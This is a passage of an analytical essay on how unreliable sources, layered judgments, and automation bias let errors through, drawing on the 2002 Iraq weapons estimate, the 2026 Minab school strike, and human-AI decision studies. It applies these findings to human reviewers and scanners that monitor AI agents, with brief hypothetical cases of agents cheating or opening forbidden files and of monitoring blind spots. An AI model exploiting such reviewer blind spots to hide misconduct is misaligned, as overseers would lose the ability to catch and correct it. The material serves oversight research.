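Suppose one urn contains 95 red balls and 5 blue, and the other has the reverse. If a fully reliable agent reports drawing a red ball, the odds are 19 to 1 that it came from the mostly red urn. An agent who tells the truth 60% of the time will report red in 59% of draws from the mostly red urn and 41% of draws from the other, so the odds are only about 1.4 to 1. A single report from this agent can never justify odds above 1.5 to 1, even if one urn is entirely red and the other entirely blue. Laboratory error limits the strength of a DNA match in the same way.

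In 1,320 problems with samples of five balls, the soldiers chose the less likely urn only once, but they were much worse at giving the odds. Most worked out the odds as if the report were true, then multiplied them by the agent's reliability. In the example above, this would give 19 × 0.6, or about 11 to 1, instead of 1.4 to 1. Johnson left out one soldier who had given odds below 1. On average, the other 21 soldiers' odds correlated 0.31 with the correct odds and 0.80 with the odds this shortcut would produce.

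Johnson points out that the soldiers did take reliability into account, so this is not quite the best guess error. But they overlooked that a false report of red meant the ball was blue, which was evidence for the other urn. They also failed to see that doubt about the source should weaken strong evidence more than weak evidence. An agent who is right 60% of the time reduces odds of 19 to 1 to about 1.4 to 1, and odds of 3 to 1 to about 1.2 to 1, so the strength of the reported evidence hardly matters.

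When the agent was fully reliable, the soldiers' odds were generally too low, and this caution partly offset the other error. Their odds were generally too high only with the least reliable agent. Johnson warns that the task was simple and artificial, and that the findings need testing in realistic conditions. Real investigators might do worse, since nobody tells them exactly how reliable their sources are.

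Schum and Martin used evidence closer to that in a trial. When people had to combine a lot of it in their heads, they tended to count redundant testimony twice, and sometimes treated testimony that contradicted an earlier witness as supporting that witness. These inconsistencies did not occur when people judged the same evidence in small logical steps. Johnson suggests a similar remedy, making analysts list what else might have happened besides the reported event. People may be able to carry doubt forward, but they seem to lose it when they have to combine too much at once, as they usually do in a large investigation.

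### Layering in the 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons

In October 2002, American intelligence agencies produced a National Intelligence Estimate, a joint assessment for policymakers, on Iraq's weapons programmes. It stated that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme. Congress voted to authorise the use of force days later, and the United States invaded in March 2003. After the invasion, the Iraq Survey Group searched the country and found no biological weapons stockpiles, no substantial chemical stockpiles and no evidence that Iraq had tried to rebuild its capability to make nuclear weapons after 1991.

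The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report on the U.S. Intelligence Community's Prewar Intelligence Assessments on Iraq* (2004) traced several of these errors to "layering", which it defined as building an assessment mainly on earlier judgments, without substantial new intelligence. The committee considered layering legitimate and often useful, but only if analysts carry the uncertainty of the earlier judgments into the new one.

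In the clearest example, analysts judged that the presence of a particular tanker truck was a possible sign of chemical or biological weapons activity. Largely on that basis, they judged that Iraq might have been moving chemical weapons in the spring of 2002. They then relied mainly on this second judgment to claim that Iraq had resumed chemical weapons production and had stockpiled up to 500 metric tons of chemical agents, much of it in the previous year.

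The committee did not put probabilities on these judgments. But suppose the first had a 70% chance of being right, each of the other two had a 70% chance if the one before it was right, and there was no other evidence. The chance that all three were right would be only 34%.

In the estimate, the analysts wrote that they had "little specific information" about the stockpile, and they qualified the amounts with "probably" and "possibly." But they did not explain that their judgment about the stockpile depended on two earlier judgments and ultimately on a truck. A reader could see that the analysts were unsure how much chemical agent Iraq had, but not how weak the evidence was that Iraq had resumed making it.

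More of the doubt disappeared in the summary. At a news conference after the committee's report came out, CIA deputy director John McLaughlin conceded that it was a significant error to publish the key judgments at the front of the estimate without sufficient caveats, according to PBS's *Intelligence Failures Background Report*. The full text explained the uncertainties and disagreements much better, but some readers had apparently not read it.

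Kerr, Wolfe and colleagues (2005), former senior intelligence officers whom the CIA had hired to review its work, describe a similar pattern in *Issues for the US Intelligence Community*. They write that many reports contained suitable caveats, but the growing need for caveats did not prompt anyone to question the basic assumptions, so heavily qualified judgments became accepted facts.

### The aluminium tubes

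The nuclear judgment depended heavily on Iraq's attempts to buy high-strength aluminium tubes. Most of the agencies thought Iraq wanted them for centrifuges, which enrich uranium. That view supported the judgment that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme, which in turn supported the judgment that it would probably have a nuclear weapon within the decade if nobody stopped it.

According to *Case Study*, the Iraq chapter of a presidential commission's later report, the analysts concentrated on whether the tubes could work in centrifuges and effectively set aside evidence that the tubes were better suited to rockets. The tubes had the same dimensions and material as those in conventional rockets that Iraq had declared to inspectors in 1996.

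The tubes could work in a centrifuge, which was relevant, but to form a likelihood ratio the analysts also had to ask how probable the purchase would be if Iraq were simply making more rockets. The purchase would be very probable in that case, and the Iraq Survey Group eventually concluded that rockets were the best explanation.

Several chances to correct the judgment were missed. The CIA tested the tubes without inviting the nuclear experts at the Department of Energy. A CIA analyst told the Senate Intelligence Committee that the agency was "trying to prove some things that we wanted to prove". Analysts had been arguing about the tubes since the spring of 2001, but George Tenet, who headed both the CIA and the wider intelligence community, told the committee he did not learn of the disagreement until September 2002. McLaughlin disputes that the CIA pushed dissent aside, and says in the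 Los Angeles Times' *CIA Iraq ‘Failures’ Condemned* that the estimate discussed the tubes "to a fault".

### One source, many reports

The estimate also stated that all the key parts of Iraq's biological weapons programme were active, and that most were larger and more advanced than before the 1991 Gulf War. This judgment depended mainly on the belief that Iraq could make biological agents in mobile facilities. Nearly all the information about those facilities came from one source, code-named Curveball. The commission found that Curveball had made the story up.

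Another country's officers questioned Curveball, and American intelligence officers had no direct access to him. The American officers responsible for the case mostly translated the reports and passed them on, so no one in the American chain had properly tested the source. CIA analysts then gave the reports too much weight because the reports fitted what the analysts already believed.

Some officials doubted Curveball, but most biological weapons analysts outside the CIA did not hear about those doubts. Serious doubts also spread within the intelligence agencies after the estimate appeared, but they did not reach Colin Powell, the secretary of state, who was trying to remove questionable material from his speech to the United Nations making the case against Iraq.

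Analysts can give a report more weight because it is detailed, but an unreliable source limits how strong the evidence can be, however detailed the report. Curveball's description of a mobile laboratory could have been strong evidence if it were accurate, but its value was limited by the chance that he would tell such a story even if no laboratory existed.

Repetition added to the problem. The President received short intelligence articles each morning, and *Case Study* notes that frequent reports on the same subject gave an impression of confirmation even when they all came from one source. Kerr and colleagues found that the CIA's clandestine reports too often described a single source in different ways, so analysts also thought they had more independent support than they did.

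The effect can be large. If two independent reports each have a likelihood ratio of 5, their combined ratio is 25. If the second only repeats the first, the ratio is still 5, and ten more repetitions would not change it. Treating a repeated report as independent is the same double counting that Schum and Martin saw in their experiments, but the analysts' mistake is easier to excuse because the descriptions they read concealed the repetition.

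Another source's information appeared in both the October 2002 estimate and Powell's February 2003 speech, although officials had identified the source as a fabricator almost a year before the speech. The Defense Intelligence Agency, which had sent out the original report, did not make sure that people stopped using it. The intelligence agencies had no uniform rule requiring them to recall or reissue a report when its source proved false.

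This failure is in some ways more troubling than the one over Curveball. To judge Curveball better, the agencies would have had to resolve a difficult question about a source they could not meet. Here they had already found the error and only had to tell the people relying on it. An analyst who read the original report would have seen no sign that an error had been found, so someone has to be responsible for recalling bad results.

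### Whether the starting hypothesis was reasonable

The analysts had good reasons to suspect Iraq. It had used chemical weapons, lied to inspectors and failed to account for weapons it had once declared. Before the 1991 war, American analysts had badly underestimated its nuclear programme. In 2002, other countries' intelligence services also thought Iraq possessed banned weapons. Only a handful of Saddam Hussein's closest advisers knew about some of the decisions to abandon them.

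The commission therefore called the initial hypothesis "not unreasonable". The Senate committee also thought it reasonable to suspect that Iraq had kept some of its old weapons. McLaughlin, the deputy director, went further and said the estimate's judgments were not unreasonable at the time. He also complained that the committee had spent a year dissecting a document the agencies had to produce in less than a month.

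The defence of the hypothesis is convincing, but it does not excuse how analysts treated later evidence. According to *Case Study*, analysts gradually came to treat the hypothesis as a presumption, so they in effect required proof that Iraq did not have banned weapons. Some took contradictory information as a sign that Iraq was hiding the weapons. When inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002 and found no active programmes, many analysts thought this unimportant.

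If a hypothesis predicts that inspectors will either find weapons or miss them because they are well hidden, a failure to find weapons can be only weak evidence against it, and should count for very little in its favour. The analysts suspected Iraq because of its history, and they used the same history to interpret ambiguous purchases as weapons activity. They then treated those purchases as further evidence, so they probably counted the history more than once, even when they had several genuine reports.

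The way the agencies collected information made this worse. Kerr and colleagues found that the agencies concentrated on filling in details about the programmes and did not set out to test whether the programmes still existed. The Senate committee adds that collectors and analysts tended to assume that sources who denied that the weapons existed were lying or badly informed. More information gathered and sorted in this way would not necessarily have corrected the estimate.

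Both official inquiries concluded that political pressure had not changed the analysts' judgments. Senator John D. Rockefeller IV, the committee's vice chairman, still called its report incomplete because it did not examine whether the Bush administration had misused the intelligence.

Careful analysts might also have concluded that Iraq probably had some chemical or biological weapons. They would have been wrong, but policymakers would have known how little evidence there was. The commission similarly wrote that the agencies should have been "less wrong" and, more importantly, more candid about what they did not know.

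### The Minab school strike

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war against Iran, an American strike hit a primary school in the southern Iranian town of Minab. Outdated information may have contributed to the mistake, but there is still no official explanation. *A US missile killed Iranian schoolchildren four months ago*, an Associated Press report (Frankel, 2026), describes the strike as the deadliest reported in the war. Most reports put the number of dead between 150 and 175, including at least 123 children, according to *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026).

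An investigation began in March, and its staff interviewed service members involved in the strike. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* relays a CNN report that the military had delayed a related review of the intelligence. In July, lawmakers demanded the findings (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). In October, Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026) reported that the Pentagon intended to release them only after the midterm elections. The Pentagon had still not released them by 26 November, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026).

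The public therefore knows about the causes from press reports. Erfan's newsletter summarises a Bloomberg investigation in which officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon review blamed flawed intelligence, old satellite images, staffing cuts and too much reliance on AI. Newsweek also mentions ignored warnings. Erfan's headline, which has the Pentagon blaming AI, goes further than this evidence, because the Pentagon has published no such finding and the officials named AI as only one of several factors.

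Suspicion of AI had begun much earlier. Less than a month after the strike, Livingstone (2026), in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push*, reported a Ukrainian drone developer's view that the strike had exposed a familiar danger of semi-autonomous warfare. This was an informed opinion about a type of risk, and it cannot replace evidence about what happened in Minab.

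The software is Maven, an AI-enabled targeting system from Palantir. Newsweek reports that it helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026). TIME's *Palantir's New Pitch* (2026) links the company's more recent emphasis on protecting civilians to its political challenge in Washington. That emphasis is not evidence either way about the cause of the strike.

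Maven reportedly used Anthropic's model Claude at the time. The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used...* (June 2026) reports that the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike. Amodei also said that a human makes the final decision.

The companies' statements and the reported causes could all be true. If a database still listed the school as a military building, a targeting system could process that record correctly and recommend the wrong target. A person could then approve the strike after looking at the same outdated record. To find out whether this happened, investigators would need to know what the database contained, how old the images were, what the software recommended and what the person who approved the strike could see. The Pentagon has not published its findings on any of these points.

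## How a tool's answer changes what people see and check

The chance that an error survives an investigation depends heavily on the share of errors people catch when they check the results. That share can depend on the tool's answer as well as the reviewer's skill. Reviewers usually see the answer before or alongside the evidence, and it can affect where they look and what they think they see. They may then catch fewer of the tool's errors than they would working alone.

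Automation bias, or giving a machine's output too much weight, leads to two kinds of error. An omission error is missing a problem because the tool did not flag it. For example, a scanner fails to flag a transcript in which an agent plainly cheats, so the reviewer passes it. A commission error is acting on a tool's wrong advice. For example, a scanner flags an agent for opening a forbidden file, and the reviewer reports the agent even though the transcript shows that the user had given permission.

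Much of the early research was about flying. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, gave students a simulated flight task that included watching a set of gauges. Some students had an automated aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to mention an event, these students missed it more often than students who had no aid. When the aid gave wrong advice, students often followed it, even though it went against their training and the gauges were correct.

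Some omission errors result from what a team chooses to read. If reviewers read only the transcripts a scanner flags, they will miss whatever the scanner misses, however alert they are. Automation bias is a further problem because it affects people even when the evidence is in front of them.

### Looking less, or looking and discounting

One main explanation is that people with a tool look less at the raw evidence. The other is that they look at it but discount it, so evidence against the tool's answer seems weaker than it is.

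Requiring reviewers to open every transcript should help if a tool's answer makes them look less. If it instead makes them discount what they see, the requirement would mainly produce a record that they had looked.

Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed the research in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* and concluded that attention was central to both problems. People tend to neglect an automated system when other tasks compete for their attention. But in some experiments the review describes, people opened all the information they needed to see that the system's advice was wrong, looked at it without taking it in, and followed the advice.

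Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020), in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, tried to separate the two explanations. They asked 376 paid volunteers in Maryland to compare 12 pairs of photographs and rate how certain they were that each pair showed the same person. One group saw only the photographs. The other groups also saw a label, "same person" or "different people", and read that it came from either a computer or a human. Each pair was labelled "same person" for half of these volunteers and "different people" for the other half, so the labels did not indicate whether the photographs matched. The researchers left out 33 volunteers who had misjudged pairs of celebrities.

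They analysed the answers with signal detection theory, which treats a judgment like this as a comparison between how similar two faces seem and a personal threshold. Suppose H is the share of same-person pairs that people call "same", and F is the share of different-person pairs that they wrongly call "same". Writing z(p) for the point on a standard normal curve that has a proportion p of the curve below it:

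sensitivity = z(H) − z(F)

threshold = −(z(H) + z(F)) / 2

Sensitivity measures how well people can tell the two kinds of pair apart. The threshold measures how much similarity they need to answer "same". If a label drew attention away from the faces, sensitivity should fall. If it only made one answer easier to accept, the threshold should move while sensitivity stays about the same.

| Label | Same-person pairs called "same" (H) | Different-person pairs called "same" (F) | Sensitivity | Threshold |
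|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 19% | 1.39 | 0.16 |
| "Same person" | 72% | 25% | 1.24 | 0.05 |
| "Different people" | 66% | 17% | 1.38 | 0.27 |

The labels clearly shifted people's threshold for judging that two photographs showed the same person. A label could move someone from "not sure" to "somewhat certain" of a match. Sensitivity did not clearly change, since its confidence intervals overlap and a second measure that covers every possible threshold also hardly changed. These results are good evidence that a tool's answer can influence people who are still examining the material properly, although the study was too small to rule out a slight loss of attention.

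The volunteers also had unlimited time, only a dozen or so pairs to judge and no competing task, so they had little reason to skip the evidence. A reviewer with several thousand transcripts has much more reason to skip it. Both explanations are probably right, and how much each one matters likely depends on how busy people are.

Of the volunteers, 18% distrusted other people's ability to identify a face and 8% distrusted a computer's, but labels from the two sources influenced them equally. Part of what researchers call automation bias may therefore be the influence of any earlier answer, which would also affect a reviewer who reads a colleague's verdict first.

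Moving the threshold can be reasonable. If a face-matching system is right 95% of the time, its answer is strong evidence, and a sensible person should need less similarity before agreeing with it. But it is a problem if the person then reports having confirmed the answer by examining the faces. Anyone who treats the system's answer and the person's judgment as independent findings will count part of the same evidence twice, as analysts did with repeated reports about Iraq.

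### Fingerprint examiners and ranked lists

Fingerprint examiners have used search software since the 1980s. An automated fingerprint identification system compares a print from a crime scene with a database and lists the most similar prints, usually with a score for each. *First impressions matter* compares these systems to internet search engines and notes that no vendor has claimed that its system can determine the source of a partial crime-scene print. The examiner makes that decision. The FBI's mistaken match after the Madrid bombings began with such a list.

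The most likely match is at the top of the list, and most successful searches find the right print there, so examiners have good reason to expect it in first place. *Impact of Human-Technology Cooperation and Distributed Cognition in Forensic Science* (Dror, Wertheim and colleagues, 2012) tested whether this expectation affects their decisions. The researchers gave 23 examiners a total of 3,680 lists as part of their normal casework, with 15 candidates per list, for 55,200 comparisons. Some lists included the matching print, which the researchers put first, last or close to either end.

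The matching print's position in the list affected how often examiners missed it, by wrongly excluding it or calling the comparison inconclusive when it wasn't. False identifications were more common near the top of the list. Examiners sometimes made them even when the true match was further down, so a single wrong decision could implicate the wrong person and leave the right one unidentified.

Dror and Wertheim (2011) add in *Quantified Assessment of AFIS Contextual Information on Accuracy and Reliability*, an earlier report on the research, that position mattered most when examiners spent less time on a comparison. The scores had no effect. Stewart and Kukucka (2025) write in *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* that examiners also spent more time on whichever print was first. This fits the explanation that people look less, since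 an examiner who expects to find the match at the top may hurry through the rest.

The experiment is especially valuable because it tested trained examiners on lists that arrived with their ordinary work. It also shows that a tool can influence people without giving an explicit answer. If a scanner ranks 500 transcripts from most to least suspicious, a tired reviewer may well treat number 480 as harmless, even though the scanner only ranked it as less suspicious than most of the others.

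### Random scores and similar faces

Police use facial recognition software in much the same way. The software compares a picture of an unknown person, often from a security camera, with a database and returns a list of candidates, usually with a confidence score for each. Stewart and Kukucka tested whether the scores influenced 149 members of the public recruited online. The participants saw an image of an armed robber next to each of three candidates, with scores of 98, 90 and 84. The researchers had assigned the scores at random, and all three candidates were presumably innocent people who happened to look similar.

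The scores affected how similar the faces seemed. On a scale from 1 to 7, participants gave an average rating of 4.21 to the candidate with a score of 98, 3.58 to the one with 90 and 3.20 to the one with 84. But the scores did not affect whom participants identified as the robber. Of the 110 who picked someone, 34.5% chose the candidate with the highest score, 31.8% the middle one and 33.6% the lowest.

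In a second task, the same participants saw three other candidates with randomly assigned facts about their past. The pattern was nearly the reverse of the first task. The facts had only a marginal overall effect on similarity ratings, but 51% of the participants who picked someone chose the candidate with previous convictions for similar crimes. About 26% chose the one who had supposedly been in prison at the time, and 23% chose the one who had served in the military.

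Stewart and Kukucka conclude that both kinds of information impeded identification, but for the scores this goes further than their results. The scores did not increase wrong choices of the top candidate. They did change impressions of similarity, which could matter in a real case, for instance if an examiner describes the resemblance to a jury.

It is also unclear how closely the participants paid attention. At the end, they were shown six statements about the candidates they had seen and had to pick out the true ones. The researchers had planned to exclude anyone who made more than one mistake, but only 21 of the 149 would have remained, so they kept everyone. They argue that inattention usually weakens such effects, which would make their estimates too low. That is plausible, but it also means that finding no effect on identifications is weak evidence that scores are harmless. Comparing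 the two tasks cannot show whether stories influence people more than numbers, because the candidates were all white in the first task and all black in the second, and most participants were white.

The participants were not professionals, but this matters less than it might seem, because a US government report cited in the study found that only 5% of the FBI agents who used facial recognition had completed formal training in it. The researchers recommend hiding the scores at least until the examiner has recorded a decision.

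### How a tool can raise accuracy and hide its own errors

*Simulated Automated Facial Recognition Systems as Decision-Aids in Forensic Face Matching Tasks* (Carragher and Hancock, 2022) reports five experiments in which British participants judged 84 pairs of photographs alone and then another 84 with a system's answer on the screen. A control group judged both sets alone. The researchers based the system's answers on those of a real face-matching program but added errors, because the program had made none. They told participants to correct the system when they thought it was wrong.

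| System's accuracy | What differed | People alone | People with the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97.6% | Answer only | 75.5% | 83.5% |
| 97.6% | Answer and similarity score | 76.2% | 86.6% |
| 92.9% | Participants knew the accuracy | 76.6% | 84.0% |
| 92.9% | Participants did not know it | 74.3% | 81.2% |
| 54.8% | Participants knew the accuracy | 73.9% | 73.6% |
| 54.8% | Participants did not know it | 76.0% | 75.0% |
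| 90.5% | System wrong on the easiest pairs | 75.3% | 82.9% |
| 90.5% | System wrong on the hardest pairs | 76.5% | 83.1% |

The accurate systems helped in every experiment, and the control groups did not improve. But people got worse at the pairs the system got wrong. In the first experiment, their accuracy on those pairs fell by about 5 percentage points when the photographs showed the same person and 15 when they showed different people. These figures are rough because they come from only four pairs.

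The last experiment is a better test. For one group, the system's errors were all on pairs that at least 89% of people had judged correctly without help. People's accuracy on these easy pairs fell when the system was wrong, and the group did worse overall than the system alone. Carragher and Hancock had expected people to correct these errors, which should have been the easiest for them to catch, and so do better than the system. Accuracy fell further when the errors were on the hardest pairs, probably because people were less sure of their own answers.

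These results are compatible because a good tool is rarely wrong. Suppose a reviewer judges 1,000 transcripts and is right 76% of the time without help. A scanner is right about 950 of them and wrong about 50. When the reviewer can see the scanner's answers, they are right 86% of the time when the scanner is right but only 50% of the time when it is wrong. The reviewer now judges 817 + 25 = 842 transcripts correctly, compared with 760 before. But they judge only 25 of the scanner's 50 errors correctly, compared with 38 without help.

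More generally, if the tool is right in a share r of cases, and people gain g in accuracy on those cases and lose l on the rest, the change in average accuracy is:

r × g − (1 − r) × l

When a tool is right 95% of the time, using it lowers people's average accuracy only if the accuracy they lose when it is wrong is more than 19 times what they gain when it is right. At 99%, the loss would have to be more than 99 times the gain. So as a tool improves, average accuracy becomes a weaker measure of whether people can catch its remaining errors.

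If all mistakes are about equally serious, the reviewer should use the scanner, because it prevents 82 mistakes overall. But if the scanner tends to miss the most carefully hidden misconduct, the 25 uncaught errors could matter more than all the mistakes it prevented.

The same experiments also suggest that people don't simply obey machines. In the first one, the system was wrong on 2.4% of pairs and people using it were wrong on 16.5%. So on at least 14% of pairs, people gave a wrong answer when the right one was on the screen. They would have made far fewer mistakes by accepting every answer. A system that was right only 54.8% of the time did not lead people to make more mistakes, even when nobody had told them how poor it was. People apparently had a fair sense of how good a system was overall but little idea of when it was wrong.

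### Greek teachers and a wrong mark

Matching strangers' faces is difficult, so people who accept a wrong answer may be unable to tell that it is wrong. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, removed most of that difficulty. They showed 1,339 Greek teachers a student's exercise in the teacher's own subject, with a list that marked each of its five answers as correct or incorrect. The exercise came with a suggested mark of 5 out of 10, and the teachers had to give their own mark.

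The suggested mark was always wrong. It was too low for the exercise some teachers saw, which had four correct answers and deserved 8, and too high for the exercise the others saw, which had one correct answer and deserved 2. The researchers also randomly attributed the suggestion to a colleague or to an AI grader. They specified their plan before the experiment and measured how far each teacher's final mark was from the right one.

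When the suggestion was too harsh, teachers missed the right mark by an average of 1.38 points if they thought it came from a colleague and 1.58 points if they thought it came from an AI. After adjusting for differences between the teachers, the researchers estimated the effect of the AI label at 0.30 points (95% confidence interval 0.10 to 0.50). Their headline figure of a 22% larger error comes from this adjusted estimate. The unadjusted difference is 0.20 points, or about 14%.

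When the suggestion was too lenient, the label made no clear difference. The average gap was 1.93 points when the suggestion was labeled as a colleague's and 1.81 when it was labeled as an AI's. The confidence interval includes an effect as large as the one for harsh marks, but a combined analysis found that the label's effect depended on the direction of the error.

The label may be the smaller part of the problem. Teachers who could work out the right mark by counting were still well over a point off on average, whoever had supposedly suggested the 5. No group graded without a suggestion, so the experiment cannot show how much of this gap the suggestion caused. Some teachers may also have disagreed that every answer deserved equal credit.

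The researchers looked for traits associated with failing to correct the harsh AI mark. The label had a clear effect among teachers who were under 51, had a master's degree or doctorate, taught humanities, or rated their own technological skills highly. Among older teachers, those with only a bachelor's degree, science teachers and those less confident with technology, the effect was small and could have been chance. Monash Business School's *AI blind spot* presents this pattern as one of the most striking findings. Goulas and colleagues are more cautious because the estimates for some of these groups overlap.

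Teachers who thought the harsh grader was competent, or responsible for its decisions, tended to leave the mark further from the right one. The researchers estimate that perceived competence accounts for about 73% of the label's effect and perceived responsibility for about 47%. These add up to more than 100% because they overlap. Both estimates are only suggestive, because teachers answered the questions about competence and responsibility after choosing a mark and may have been justifying it.

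The paper's explanation of the 73% also requires teachers to see the AI as more able than a colleague, but the paper reports that they rated it as less able, even when the mark was harsh. The finding that harsh AI marks are harder to correct is therefore better supported than the explanation for it.

If the finding carries over to AI oversight, a reviewer might readily question a scanner that passes a suspicious transcript but defer to one that flags a harmless transcript, because severity can look like rigour. This would need testing on reviewers, who face different pressures from teachers.

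### Knowledge of AI and national-security decisions

Horowitz and Kahn studied a much larger and more varied group in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024). In their preregistered experiment, 9,000 adults in nine countries tried to identify aircraft, with suggestions from either a human analyst or an AI system. The researchers wanted to know how people's knowledge and experience of AI affected their willingness to change an answer.

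People who knew the least about AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those who knew a little more were the most prone to automation bias, and the tendency levelled off among those who knew the most. Task difficulty, general trust in AI and how the adviser's competence was described also mattered.

This may help explain the Greek result. Teachers who describe themselves as good with technology do not necessarily know much about how AI fails, and some may be just familiar enough with it to trust it. That is a guess, because the two studies measured different things. The participants in the nine countries were also members of the public, and military officers with training, rules and real consequences to consider might behave differently.

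### When people gain from tools or reject them

The strongest evidence that people can work well with AI comes from breast cancer screening. In January 2026, Gommers and colleagues published the full results of a Swedish randomised trial of about 106,000 women. In the AI group, software scored each examination for risk and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist read the lower-risk examinations and two read the highest-risk ones. In the other group, two radiologists read every examination without AI.

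Screening detected 80.5% of cancers in the AI group and 73.8% in the other group, and false alarms were no more common with AI. Earlier results from the trial showed that AI cut the radiologists' reading work by 44%. Automation bias did not cancel out the benefit.

The trial did not directly measure how often radiologists corrected the software when it was wrong, but it did count the cancers that doctors diagnosed before the women's next screening, when many silent misses come to light. These cancers were 12% less common in the AI group, a difference that could have been due to chance. So there was no sign that relying on the software led radiologists to miss more cancers. Overseers of AI systems seldom get a comparable later check, because misconduct that everyone missed may never be discovered.

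People can also trust tools too little. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, found that people who had watched an algorithm make forecasting mistakes became less willing to rely on it, even when they had seen it do better than a human forecaster. This finding is compatible with automation bias because people lose confidence in a tool over mistakes they notice, and silent errors go unnoticed. Users could therefore lose trust in a scanner that makes a few obvious, harmless mistakes and keep trusting one with a serious hidden fault.

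*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a meta-analysis of 106 experiments and the broadest comparison, found that people working with AI did better on average than people alone, but worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI. The combination tended to lose accuracy in decision tasks and to gain in tasks that involved creating something. It also did better when the person alone was more accurate than the AI, and worse when the AI was more accurate. The face-matching experiments fit this pattern closely.

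Deferring to the AI whenever it is more accurate may be sensible for some routine decisions, but it would be a strange policy for oversight, where a large part of the person's job is to notice when the AI is wrong. Results also vary a lot around the average, and the Swedish trial suggests that dividing the work well can matter more than whether AI is involved.

### Whether warnings and training help

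The simplest remedy is to tell people that the tool makes mistakes. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) tested this with a fictional medical task. In the first of three experiments, 175 students judged whether images of tissue had more dark or light cells, which they could do well without help. An AI system gave correct advice on 50 of 60 images but was wrong on all ten that had 40% dark cells.

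Students who had read nothing about the AI's accuracy misjudged 29% of the ten images on which its advice was wrong. Those who had read that 80% of its recommendations were correct misjudged 20%, and those who had read that 20% were wrong misjudged 13%. Every group misjudged only 5% to 7% of the images with 60% dark cells, which should have been about as difficult but came with correct advice. The warnings seem to have prevented many errors, but even the students who received the most effective one did worse when the AI was wrong.

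The statistical support is weaker than the averages suggest. The only clear difference was between students who got the "20% wrong" message and those who got no information, and only in the second half of the trials with AI. The apparent advantage of "20% wrong" over "80% correct" could have been due to chance. The warning did not seem to make students reject good advice, since the groups did about equally well on the other images.

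The students who had received no information followed the AI's wrong advice the most, but they later estimated that it was wrong 22% of the time, closer to the true 17% than the other groups' estimates. In the work on faces, people could likewise judge a system's general quality without spotting its particular mistakes. Carragher and Hancock also found that telling people a system's exact accuracy made no significant difference to how well they used it.

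The AI's influence may also last after people stop using it. After the researchers disconnected the system, students who had received no information still misjudged 19% of the images with 40% dark cells, but only 3% of those with 60%. The groups no longer differed significantly, so it is unclear whether the warning protected students then. In a second experiment, a general warning about errors and bias reduced how much people adopted the AI's bias. In the third, warned participants who used the AI still made more errors than people who had worked without it.

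An overseer who has picked up a scanner's tendencies may therefore be a poor choice to check it independently later. The experiment was short and artificial, but a reviewer who has spent months reading one scanner's output has had far more exposure than these students.

The evidence for explanations is mixed, although they let a person inspect the tool's reasons, which warnings do not. Vicente and Matute cite some studies in which explanations reduced reliance on wrong advice and others in which they increased it. In their meta-analysis, Vaccaro and colleagues found that explanations had no significant effect on how well people and AI performed together.

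Professional experience offers limited protection. Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that automation bias affects experts as well as novices and that training and instructions cannot prevent it, but the experiments with warnings suggest that instructions can at least reduce it. The fingerprint examiners were experts and still responded to the order of a list. Stewart and Kukucka also describe a mock crime scene study in which misleading information influenced experienced investigators as much as students.

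Experience improves people's judgment only if they find out when they were wrong, and silent errors prevent that. A reviewer who approves a bad transcript usually hears nothing more about it, and may become more confident with each bad transcript approved. Training that lets people make such mistakes and then shows them what they missed would provide some of this feedback.

Monash Business School reports a similar view from Rigissa Megalokonomou, one of the researchers behind the Greek experiment. She says telling people that AI can be wrong is not enough, and that training has to show them how and when their own judgment is likely to fail. In August 2026 her team was still developing such a programme for teachers.

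## Why several checks can share one error

When one check is unreliable, the usual remedy is to add another. Accident investigators often explain this with the Swiss cheese model, which the psychologist James Reason published in 1990. Each safeguard is like a slice of cheese with holes in it, and an error causes harm only if it passes through a hole in every slice. This should be rare, because a hole in one slice will usually have solid cheese behind it. But Dror (2025) points out in *Biased and Biasing* that this works only if the slices are independent. If something puts the holes in the same place, five slices may stop few more errors than one would.

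### How much a second check adds

Suppose two reviewers each miss 20% of a tool's errors. If their misses are independent, both will miss 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%. If they tend to miss the same errors, the figure is higher. For two reviewers with the same miss rate m, and a correlation of ρ between their misses:

share of errors that both miss = m² + ρ × m(1 − m)

With a correlation of 0.5, this is 0.04 + 0.5 × 0.16, or 12%, so three times as many errors get through. The table shows other values for the same two reviewers.

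| Correlation between misses | Errors both reviewers miss | Share of the first reviewer's misses that the second catches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 80% |
| 0.25 | 8% | 60% |
| 0.5 | 12% | 40% |
| 0.75 | 16% | 20% |
| 1 | 20% | 0% |

Two reviewers whose misses are correlated can let more errors through than two less accurate reviewers who work independently. If each reviewer misses 10% of errors and their misses have a correlation of 0.5, both will miss 5.5% of errors. Two independent reviewers who each miss 20% will both miss 4%.

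Reviewers can miss the same errors without communicating, because some errors are harder to see than others. Suppose 80% of errors are obvious and each reviewer misses 5% of them, while the other 20% are subtle and each reviewer misses 80% of those. Each reviewer then misses 20% of all errors, and two reviewers both miss about 13%, nearly all of them subtle. Adding a third reviewer of the same kind would reduce the share missed by everyone only to about 10%. If three reviewers each missed 20% independently, that share would be less than 1%.

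### Cascades, snowballs and double counting

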